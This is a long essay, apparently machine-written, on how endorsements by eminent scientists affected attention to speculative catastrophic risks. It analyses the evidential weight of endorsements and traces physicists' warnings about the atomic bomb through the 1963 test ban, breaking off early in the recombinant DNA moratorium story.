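# How endorsements from leading scientists have shaped attention to speculative catastrophic risks

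## What counts as an elite endorsement, and how to tell whether it mattered

Since 1939, leading scientists have repeatedly used their standing to warn of very large dangers that nobody had yet observed. Physicists warned of atomic war, biologists of engineered organisms, astronomers of asteroid impacts and, more recently, computer scientists of artificial intelligence (AI). Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes how closely the academic study of such dangers has followed scientists' alarms, especially those after the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some warnings were followed by treaties, research budgets or new rules, and others by very little. A warning's fame does not show whether the scientists' standing affected what followed.

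An *elite endorsement* is a public statement by scientists of high standing (Nobel laureates, founders of a field, members of national academies) that a risk deserves serious attention. Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt is a borderline case because it was private at the time. The definition depends on scientists' standing, which they can have without knowing much about the risk in question. It includes an eminent cosmologist's warning about AI but excludes one from an obscure engineer who has spent twenty years on the problem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) makes the same distinction between a reputational expert, whom many people believe to be an expert, and an objective expert, who has many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions.

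A *speculative catastrophic risk* is a possible harm on a very large scale that has not yet happened and is inferred from theory, models or extrapolation. The word "speculative" describes the evidence, not whether the danger is real. In a 1973 letter, for example, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms asked the American science academies to study the hazards, though they conceded that "no hazard has yet been established". The term *existential risk* is narrower and covers only risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A laboratory microbe that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but far from existential.

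### Why names count for more when evidence is thin

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Two of these are of little use when the danger has never occurred. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting it, and the arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot check. The layperson is left with credentials, the agreement of other experts and signs of bias, and few experts have stronger credentials than a Nobel laureate.

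Governments are in much the same position. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argues that officials turn to specialists when they are uncertain, especially after a shock, because they may no longer know which policy would serve their own interests. But he notes that earlier studies of American policy had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence, and that politics tended to decide the matter when experts split into camps.

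Prestige carries some information. Tian et al. (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, compared thousands of prizewinners with scientists of similar impact who had won no prize, and found that the prizewinners were more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways and to work across disciplines. But a talent for original research may have little to do with judging the probability of a disaster.

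### How an endorsement can work

The plainest route is that an endorsement gives people evidence. Someone who understands the science has looked at the danger and come away worried.

An eminent scientist's endorsement also attracts attention. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists receive too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who benefited from the effect and so had no personal reason to complain about it. He then extended the idea from credit to attention. Scientists cannot read everything, so they use the author's name as a cue, and a survey of psychologists found that they chose between 15% and 23% of articles based on who had written them. Journalists covering a remote and technical danger presumably do something similar.

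A third route runs through the *research agenda*, the questions that funders and scientists treat as worth money and careers. A young researcher who spends five years on a danger that colleagues find silly is gambling with a career, and a laureate who calls the danger serious improves the odds. Merton's laureates said that they had learned which problems mattered from eminent teachers, and 34 of 55 American laureates had worked under earlier prizewinners when young. (Good laboratories also pick good students, so the figure overstates what the teachers did.)

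If enough people take up the problem, they may form what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Such a network can outlast the news coverage because its members take posts in agencies and advisory bodies and bring their view of the problem with them. Sundaram applies the term to AI researchers who organise around safety and ethics.

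Finally, Haas observes that officials sometimes consult experts to legitimise a policy they already want, and that if the policy goes wrong they can point to the advice and spread the blame. A minister who quotes a laureate may therefore have changed policy because of the laureate, or may only be using the quotation to justify a policy already chosen.

These routes can reinforce one another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, a process they call an availability cascade. Some people adopt the belief because they know little and assume that others know more. Others profess it to win approval or avoid censure. Some activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, try to start cascades, and a famous scientist is an obvious person for them to recruit. The mechanism works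 equally well for true and false beliefs, so the result may be a mass scare over nothing or long-overdue attention to a real problem.

### One paper under two names

In 1968 Merton had mostly anecdotes to show how much an author's name affects a paper's reception. In the best one, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was somehow left off a manuscript. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

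In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested experimentally whether an author's prominence affects researchers' willingness to review a paper. They used a finance paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, varying which author's name, if any, the reviewers saw. Among those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Chance could easily explain the gap between the last two figures, but not Smith's advantage.

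Reviewers returned 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so fame could not have affected who agreed to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Naming Smith, the laureate, also raised the ratings on every question about quality, including whether the subject was worth investigating, which is the experiment's closest measure of an effect on research agendas. On that question, naming Inoua, the novice, did not significantly lower the ratings compared with naming no one.

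This evidence covers one paper, one field and one pair of names, and the reviewers were judging a manuscript rather than a danger. Other researchers have run experiments on AI warnings themselves. Still, these reviewers were researchers who had the full text, and they had nothing to gain by flattering Smith, who would never learn who they were. A newspaper reader has far less information to weigh against a famous name.

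But the effect may not last. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people texts on four controversial topics, attributed each version to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source, and questioned the readers before they read the texts, immediately afterwards and a month later. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the results, reports that the expert source persuaded more people at first, but four weeks later the source no longer mattered.

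### What an endorsement is worth as evidence

Suppose that a reader wants to treat a warning as evidence and nothing more. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(endorses if the risk is serious) / P(endorses if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that a risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a given scientist would warn the public with probability 30% if the risk were serious and 10% if it were not. A warning is then three times as likely if the risk is serious, so hearing one raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. A warning from a second, independent scientist with the same ratio raises the odds to 9 to 19, or about 32%. These are large updates, but the risk is still more likely than not to be not serious.

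Goldman shows that how much a second endorsement adds depends on its independence, meaning whether the second scientist is likelier to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who signs whatever the first scientist signs agrees equally often in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Someone who copies only some of the time also adds nothing if they are equally likely to copy a right judgment and a wrong one. If the second scientist would follow the first 90% of the time when the risk is serious and 80% of the time when it is not, the estimate rises only to 15%. To add much weight, the second scientist needs some chance of catching the first one's mistake, for example by doing a separate calculation or looking for flaws in the argument. An open letter with 300 signatures may therefore reflect anywhere from one independent judgment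 to 300.

The weight of a warning also depends on how the reader came to hear of it. If twenty eminent scientists each decide independently whether to speak out, with the same 30% and 10% chances as before, the probability that at least one does so is 99.9% when the risk is serious and 88% when it is not. A reader who learns only that "a Nobel laureate is worried" should therefore raise their estimate that the risk is serious from 5% to just under 6%. The number of scientists who kept quiet is much more informative, but newspapers seldom print it.

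A warning is more believable when the speaker loses money, position or reputation by giving it, which makes it a *costly signal*. Suppose that having to resign would deter a third of the scientists who would warn of a serious risk and two thirds of those who would warn of an unserious one. Warnings would then be six times as likely for a serious risk as for an unserious one, up from three times, and a single warning would raise the probability that the risk is serious from 5% to 24%. Listeners do seem to reason this way. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) report consistent findings that people trust a speaker more when the message goes against what they expected from that speaker, such as when a politician doesn't tell an audience of environmentalists what it wants to hear.

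When scientists endorse a claim against their own interests, that is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Interests can also bias scientists who are being honest. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. By the same reasoning, a warning from scientists who call for a halt to their own work should count as stronger evidence than one from scientists whose field would receive the new funding. A bias shared by a whole research community is harder to spot, because the colleagues an outsider would consult share it too.

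### Testing for influence

An endorsement's influence is separate from its weight as evidence, because a government can act on a worthless warning or ignore an excellent one. Measuring influence requires estimating the *counterfactual*, or what would probably have happened without the endorsement, which nobody can observe directly. Haas recommends tracing what the experts did, showing where it reached decision-makers, identifying the plausible alternatives it closed off, and comparing places and periods in which the experts were active with others in which they were not. For the cases from the atomic bomb to AI, this means asking four questions.

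- Did change follow the warning? If budgets were already rising, the warning earns little credit. If the change came years later, something has to connect the two, such as a committee or a group of researchers whom the warning drew in, since the first impression will have faded.
- Did decision-makers cite it? Minutes and private letters are better evidence than speeches, because an official in search of cover would put the famous name in the speech anyway.
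- Did similar warnings without famous names fail? This is the nearest that history comes to the experiment by Huber and colleagues, though two warnings rarely match in timing and content as two copies of a manuscript do.
- What else could explain the outcome? An accident, an election, a rival country's programme or a change in public mood may have done the work.

A recent case shows why the last two belong together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and the post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had been saying much the same since 2023 to less effect. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. Polls by then put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or higher,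 so the warning reached an audience already angry with the industry. A cascade may have helped too. If a laureate had posted the same message that week, the attention would now seem to be a result of scientific prestige.

The hardest difficulty is selection, because forgotten warnings leave few records. Merton mentions John Waterston, whose paper on the velocity of molecules the Royal Society rejected as "nothing but nonsense", and Gregor Mendel, who got so little response to his work on heredity that he refused to publish his later results. Historians know about both because later science proved them right. No such vindication would draw historians to an unknown researcher whom nobody heeded and who warned of a disaster that never came.

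If historians mostly remember the warnings that changed policy, they can greatly overestimate how often warnings succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings changed policy, and historians remember all 10 of those but only 5 of the other 90. The remembered warnings have a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 10%. The scholarly literature does little to correct for this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on expert networks has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Success is also hard to judge because no disaster follows either a warning that led to effective precautions or a warning about a danger that never existed. A success rate drawn from well-known cases therefore means very little. It is safer to compare a famous and an obscure messenger who warned of the same danger within a few years of each other,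 if both left a record.

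## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1963

Physicists approached the American government about an atomic bomb twice in 1939, and only the second approach carried Albert Einstein's name. Laboratories had confirmed in January that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and physicists soon suspected that each split might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In March, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics months earlier. According to the physicist Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but did nothing more. In October, President Roosevelt received a letter signed by Einstein, and ten days later a presidential committee on uranium held its first meeting.

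The two approaches differed in more than Einstein's signature. Europe had gone to war in September, and a friend of the president had taken Einstein's letter to the White House, whereas Fermi had only met Navy representatives.

### Einstein's letter and the uranium committee

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, initiated Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. He and another refugee, Eugene Wigner, consulted Einstein in July 1939, and Szilard drafted the letter, which Einstein signed on 2 August. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein was deeply involved in revising the text and deciding how to get it to the president. Einstein warned Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research, and he urged the United States to respond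 by supporting it too.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt unofficially, waited more than two months for an appointment with him. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, and was persuaded only when Sachs returned for breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt (1939) then wrote to Einstein that he had found the material "of such import that I have convened a Board" to investigate. This is direct evidence of influence, although a president thanking the world's best-known scientist would have been gracious in any case.

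The board's members were Lyman Briggs, who directed the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and the navy. On 1 November 1939 they told Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The army and navy transferred $6,000 in February 1940. By November the physicists had spent about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium. Larger contracts followed, and a year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000. Smyth compares this with the several million dollars approved by then for a single wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

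Early measurements at Columbia showed that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought, which made graphite a promising material for a reactor. However, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

### The British report

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had meanwhile found a more practical design, calculating that fast neutrons would work in nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Slow neutrons were the obvious choice because uranium absorbs them more readily, but the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the American programme went two years without considering the fast-neutron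 approach.

In July 1941, a British group code-named the MAUD Committee reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, says this report made the American effort "turn the corner". The report contained specific plans, and the committee had high credibility with Roosevelt and with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research.

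The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to ask why nobody had responded to the report. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he discovered that Briggs had put the British papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant's visit mattered because he won over Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, who pressed the case in Washington. A popular version of the story credits Oliphant with rescuing the report, but Gosling and Smyth both record that Bush and Conant, who controlled the money, had already seen a draft that summer through other channels.

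Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton reported on 6 November that between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Bush had asked the committee to check the same technical questions as the British review, which Smyth stresses it had not seen, so its agreement was an independent second opinion. Officials announced the enlarged programme just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack cannot explain the decision to expand, though it must have made the huge later budgets easier to approve. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment to the bomb and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

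### How much Einstein's name achieved

Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, something like the uranium committee might have formed anyway, and the committee that did form failed to persuade the administrators who mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History disagrees, calling the letter "vital" and noting how quickly Roosevelt set up the committee. The committee did later become the section that took over the bomb work, but the budgets fit Wellerstein's account better. Einstein's name got the physicists the president's attention and some graphite, probably sooner than they would otherwise have had them, but it did not persuade anyone to build a factory. Although few Americans knew of the MAUD Committee's members, its estimate of the bomb's size, method and date did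 much more.

Einstein's letter is so famous partly because the government publicized it. Wellerstein reports that after the bombing of Japan, officials put mimeographed copies of the letter into many early copies of Smyth's history. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so the decision to build the bomb was easier to defend if he had thought it necessary. Haas describes this use of experts as cover, although in this case the officials did it after the event.

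Germany never came close to building the bomb that Einstein had warned about. He later said that he would have done nothing had he known this. Ord nevertheless judges the fear reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, and notes that German physicists demonstrated neutron multiplication in an experimental reactor in April 1942, three months before the Americans did.

### Secret warnings, 1944 and 1945

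By 1944 some of the physicists had begun to worry more about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained the structure of the atom, was second only to Einstein in fame. Unlike Szilard, he met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in person. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. Von Hippel (2024) writes in *Not just Oppenheimer* that Roosevelt expressed interest, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told an adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

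The next attempt came from Chicago, where the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory had designed the reactors that made plutonium. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum of 11 June, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired the seven-member committee, which included Szilard. The report first argued that the United States could not keep its lead, because the basic physics was common knowledge and the Soviet Union was probably big enough to have its own uranium. It added that a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.

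The Franck Report argued that the United States should wait to use the bomb, whether or not nations could agree to control it. If they could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust an agreement required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If no agreement was possible, using the bomb early would start the arms race early, when the country was still five or six years from a substantial stockpile. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

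Franck took the memorandum to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the memorandum with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the memorandum.

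It also came late, because Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already discussed a demonstration on 31 May, when Lawrence suggested one. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the members feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. On 6 June, Stimson gave President Truman their recommendation to attack as soon as possible and without warning.

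Other eminent scientists gave the government the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a two-page paper dated 16 June 1945, Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, reported that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Three of the four had Nobel Prizes, so an official who went by credentials had no reason to prefer Franck. The two groups disagreed mostly about how Japanese leaders and Soviet diplomats would react, and both conceded that they had no special authority on politics. The four scientists also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, but the Interim Committee settled for having Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet leadership.

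Szilard then sought support from more scientists. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signatories included Wigner, but many were junior chemists and research assistants. Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge uranium works. Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle.

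The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened next. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, who held on to it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima. (Ord has the petition stopping with James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, but what Byrnes refused to pass on was apparently an earlier memorandum by Szilard.)

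There is no sign that Truman read either document, so neither is a fair test of whether scientific prestige could have changed his mind. The work was secret, so the scientists could not appeal to newspapers or Congress, and the men who carried their messages disagreed with them. Einstein's letter, by contrast, had been delivered by an ally who was willing to return and press the case. Still, better access might not have been enough. The Interim Committee had already heard the case for a demonstration from one of its own advisers and rejected it, and Bohr had met both Roosevelt and Churchill and failed to persuade them.

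### The campaign for civilian control

After the war the scientists could speak in public, and their first big fight was over who would run atomic research. The War Department had drafted the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers hold the top posts in a new atomic agency and imposed prison terms of up to five years for sharing atomic information. Truman urged Congress to support it on 3 October 1945. The House committee allowed one day of hearings and heard mainly from supporters, including Groves and Bush. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter asking for quick passage.

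Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington, rented a small office and formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. They gave interviews and speeches and taught members of Congress about atomic physics. *A peril and a hope*, Smith's (1965) history of the movement, lists its main messages: no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a major trade union federation among the scientists' allies.

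The House committee added a second day of hearings, where Szilard testified. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and a Senate committee spent much of November and December learning physics from the scientists. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative bill put five civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy. The military won an official liaison committee in exchange, and Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

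This campaign was the clearest success in the period, but individual fame doesn't fully explain it. The campaigners had Szilard and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, while Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Bush had all backed the losing bill. The campaigners had prestige as a group because they had helped to build the bomb, and congressmen were eager to meet even those they had never heard of.

There are other possible explanations for the result. The War Department had sent its bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget, and one of Truman's own officials gave him a critical analysis of it. But Time's *The Atomic Age*, written during the fight, reported that the House committee began overhauling the bill while "flooded with scientists' protests". This report and the timing both suggest that the protests mattered. The scientists also had a personal stake, since the bill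 threatened them with prison for ordinary scientific conversation. Their support for civilian control is therefore weaker evidence that it was wise, though the threat probably helped motivate them to go to Washington.

The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim, international control of the weapon. Von Hippel writes that their influence faded quickly as the public lost interest and they returned to their laboratories. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which members of Franck's committee helped to start in 1945, lasted longer. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, edited the magazine until 1973. In May 1946 he published a censored version of the report. From 1947 the cover carried the Doomsday Clock, which the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed to show how close humanity stood to catastrophe. After the Soviet test of 1949, Rabinowitch moved the clock from seven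 minutes before midnight to three.

### The Manifesto, Pugwash and fallout

By 1955 both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a manifesto about them, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 on moral grounds, helped him recruit eminent signatories. Einstein endorsed it in his last public act. The signatories warned that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", which is an existential risk in the strict sense. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) quotes them as basing this warning on radioactive particles, while admitting that nobody knew how widely these would spread. Their argument did not rely on the climatic effects that Carl Sagan later publicised.

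Russell and his co-signatories publicly asked scientists from all countries to meet and assess the danger, which scientists could do without waiting for a government. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which gave its name to a long series of conferences. These became a private channel between the two sides in the Cold War. Participants came as individuals and could talk more frankly than diplomats, though some also advised their governments.

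By then nuclear testing had given the public something more tangible to fear. In 1954 the wind carried fallout from an American test at Bikini, code-named Bravo, over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's crew came home with radiation sickness, one man died, and there was an international outcry. Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests. Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which researchers easily measured strontium-90, a radioactive fission product. The tests had visibly injured people, but the total harm from tiny doses spread across the world remained speculative.

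Linus Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that the total would be enormous. He and Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, both pointed to radioactive carbon-14, which has a half-life of more than 5,000 years, and estimated that it would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness. In 1957 Pauling began a scientists' appeal to end nuclear tests. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, reports that 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and that the list reached 11,000 worldwide within months. (She includes Einstein among the signatories, though he had died two years earlier. Famous names tend to attach themselves to causes.)

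Most of the 11,000 signers had presumably made no calculation of their own, so Sakharov's estimate is stronger evidence than thousands of their signatures. Teller led the opposing scientists, who held that such low doses did negligible harm. In an essay adapted from a 2016 talk, the historian Spencer Weart writes that researchers have still not definitively settled the question.

### Why the test ban came in 1963

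In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences with vital background work for the treaty. Gronlund also writes that the conferences laid its groundwork, and adds that scientists who had promoted a ban could share in the success.

The timing of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty only modestly supports the view that scientists' appeals helped bring it about. The treaty came six years after Pauling's petition and the first Pugwash conference, and the American, Soviet and British governments had all continued testing in the atmosphere after those appeals. Sakharov's private advice also failed. In 1961 he told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. By Sakharov's own account, Khrushchev replied that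 he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. The situation changed with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a strong reason to show that they could agree on something.

The treaty's terms also suited both governments. They could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and they did. They had reason to slow down newcomers, since Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned President Kennedy in 1963 to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years. France and China, whose arsenals were younger, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout from their tests was just as dangerous, so if the scientific case had been enough to move governments, they should have stopped much sooner.

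The scientists' influence is easier to see in what the treaty covered. By Gronlund's account, Pauling had appealed for a complete ban. The governments gave up the tests that put strontium into children's teeth but kept the ones the public would hardly notice. Without the research on fallout and the publicity that Pauling and Rotblat gave it, leaders seeking a gesture after the Cuban missile crisis would have had less reason to choose this treaty. But the injuries to the fishermen had caused an international furore three years before Pauling began collecting signatures, so he was strengthening an existing public demand.

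The evidence for Pugwash is thinner. Gronlund quotes no negotiator of the 1963 treaty who credited the conferences. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, did draft a report crediting the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to informal talks between American and Soviet scientists, but he was not a neutral judge because he had helped to organise those talks. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister under Mikhail Gorbachev, said that Russell's manifesto had inspired their "new thinking" on security some thirty years after its publication.

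### What the scientists paid

After the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, scientists who favoured arms control came under heavy surveillance, and the federation they had founded in 1945 declined until 1970. Federal officials seized 3,000 copies of Scientific American in 1950. Robert Oppenheimer lost his role as the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons in 1954, after recommending against the hydrogen bomb. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security subpoenaed Linus Pauling and questioned him about whether Communists had helped with his campaign against nuclear testing. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, the year of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

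Less famous people had less protection. Groves searched for evidence against Szilard and wrote to ask Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets, but Szilard came through largely unharmed. Few signatories of his petition continued in weapons work. Many could not get security clearances, and others objected on moral grounds. Ord says that Groves fired many of them. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the National Archives, found two lists in the same file that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation.

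Weart describes a public that was already too divided for penalties like these to make the warnings more believable, contrary to what the theory of costly signals would predict. The left came to despise Teller's side as tools of the militarists, while the right despised Pauling's side as dupes of the Communists. Americans who already suspected Pauling could take the subpoena as confirmation.

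## Biologists and recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1980

In the early 1970s molecular biologists began to worry about a danger in their own laboratories. Unlike the physicists who had opposed dropping the atomic bomb but had no say over its use, the biologists could stop the work themselves.

The danger came from recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They cut it with restriction enzymes, proteins that sever DNA at particular sequences. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut readily join. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copies the gene whenever it divides. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed using such bacteria to manufacture human hormones.

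### Berg's postponed experiment

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into E. coli, the standard laboratory bacterium, which would copy them for study. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during the controversy that followed, gives the fullest account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

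Pollack's worry was that E. coli also lives in the human gut. Engineered bacteria might escape from the laboratory, settle in someone's intestines and multiply there, spreading a cancer-causing gene to other bacteria and other people. Nobody had shown that this could happen, and there was some evidence against it. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible change in cancer rates. But Berg could not promise that his staff were safe, and he postponed the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Mertz did join SV40 DNA to a plasmid in 1972, but sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. When Berg had his laboratory staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which suggested that the virus was already getting out of the test tubes. (The vaccine could also have caused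 some of these results.)

Andrew Lewis, a little-known virologist at NIH, shared Berg's concern. He had hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes and wanted anyone who received samples to acknowledge the hazard and take precautions. At a meeting in August 1971, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed for Lewis the ways he could force him to hand over the viruses. NIH eventually adopted Lewis's policy, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers broke the agreements they had signed. In 1974, biologists complied with a much more demanding request from Berg, Watson and nine others. Comparing the two requests comes close to testing whether a scientist's fame affects compliance, although by 1974 the technique was also much easier to use, so the danger was more pressing.

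### From a conference vote to a moratorium

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The joined plasmid worked inside E. coli. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. They got about half an hour on the last morning, and the participants voted to write to the American science academies.

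The resulting letter, by Singer and Soll (1973), was modest. It described some hybrid molecules as potentially hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, but did not ask anyone to stop work. It suggested that a committee study the problem and recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary".

The National Academy of Sciences put Berg in charge. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that some of the people asking for plasmids were planning the tumour-virus experiment he had given up. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided to call for a *moratorium*, an agreed temporary halt to a line of research.

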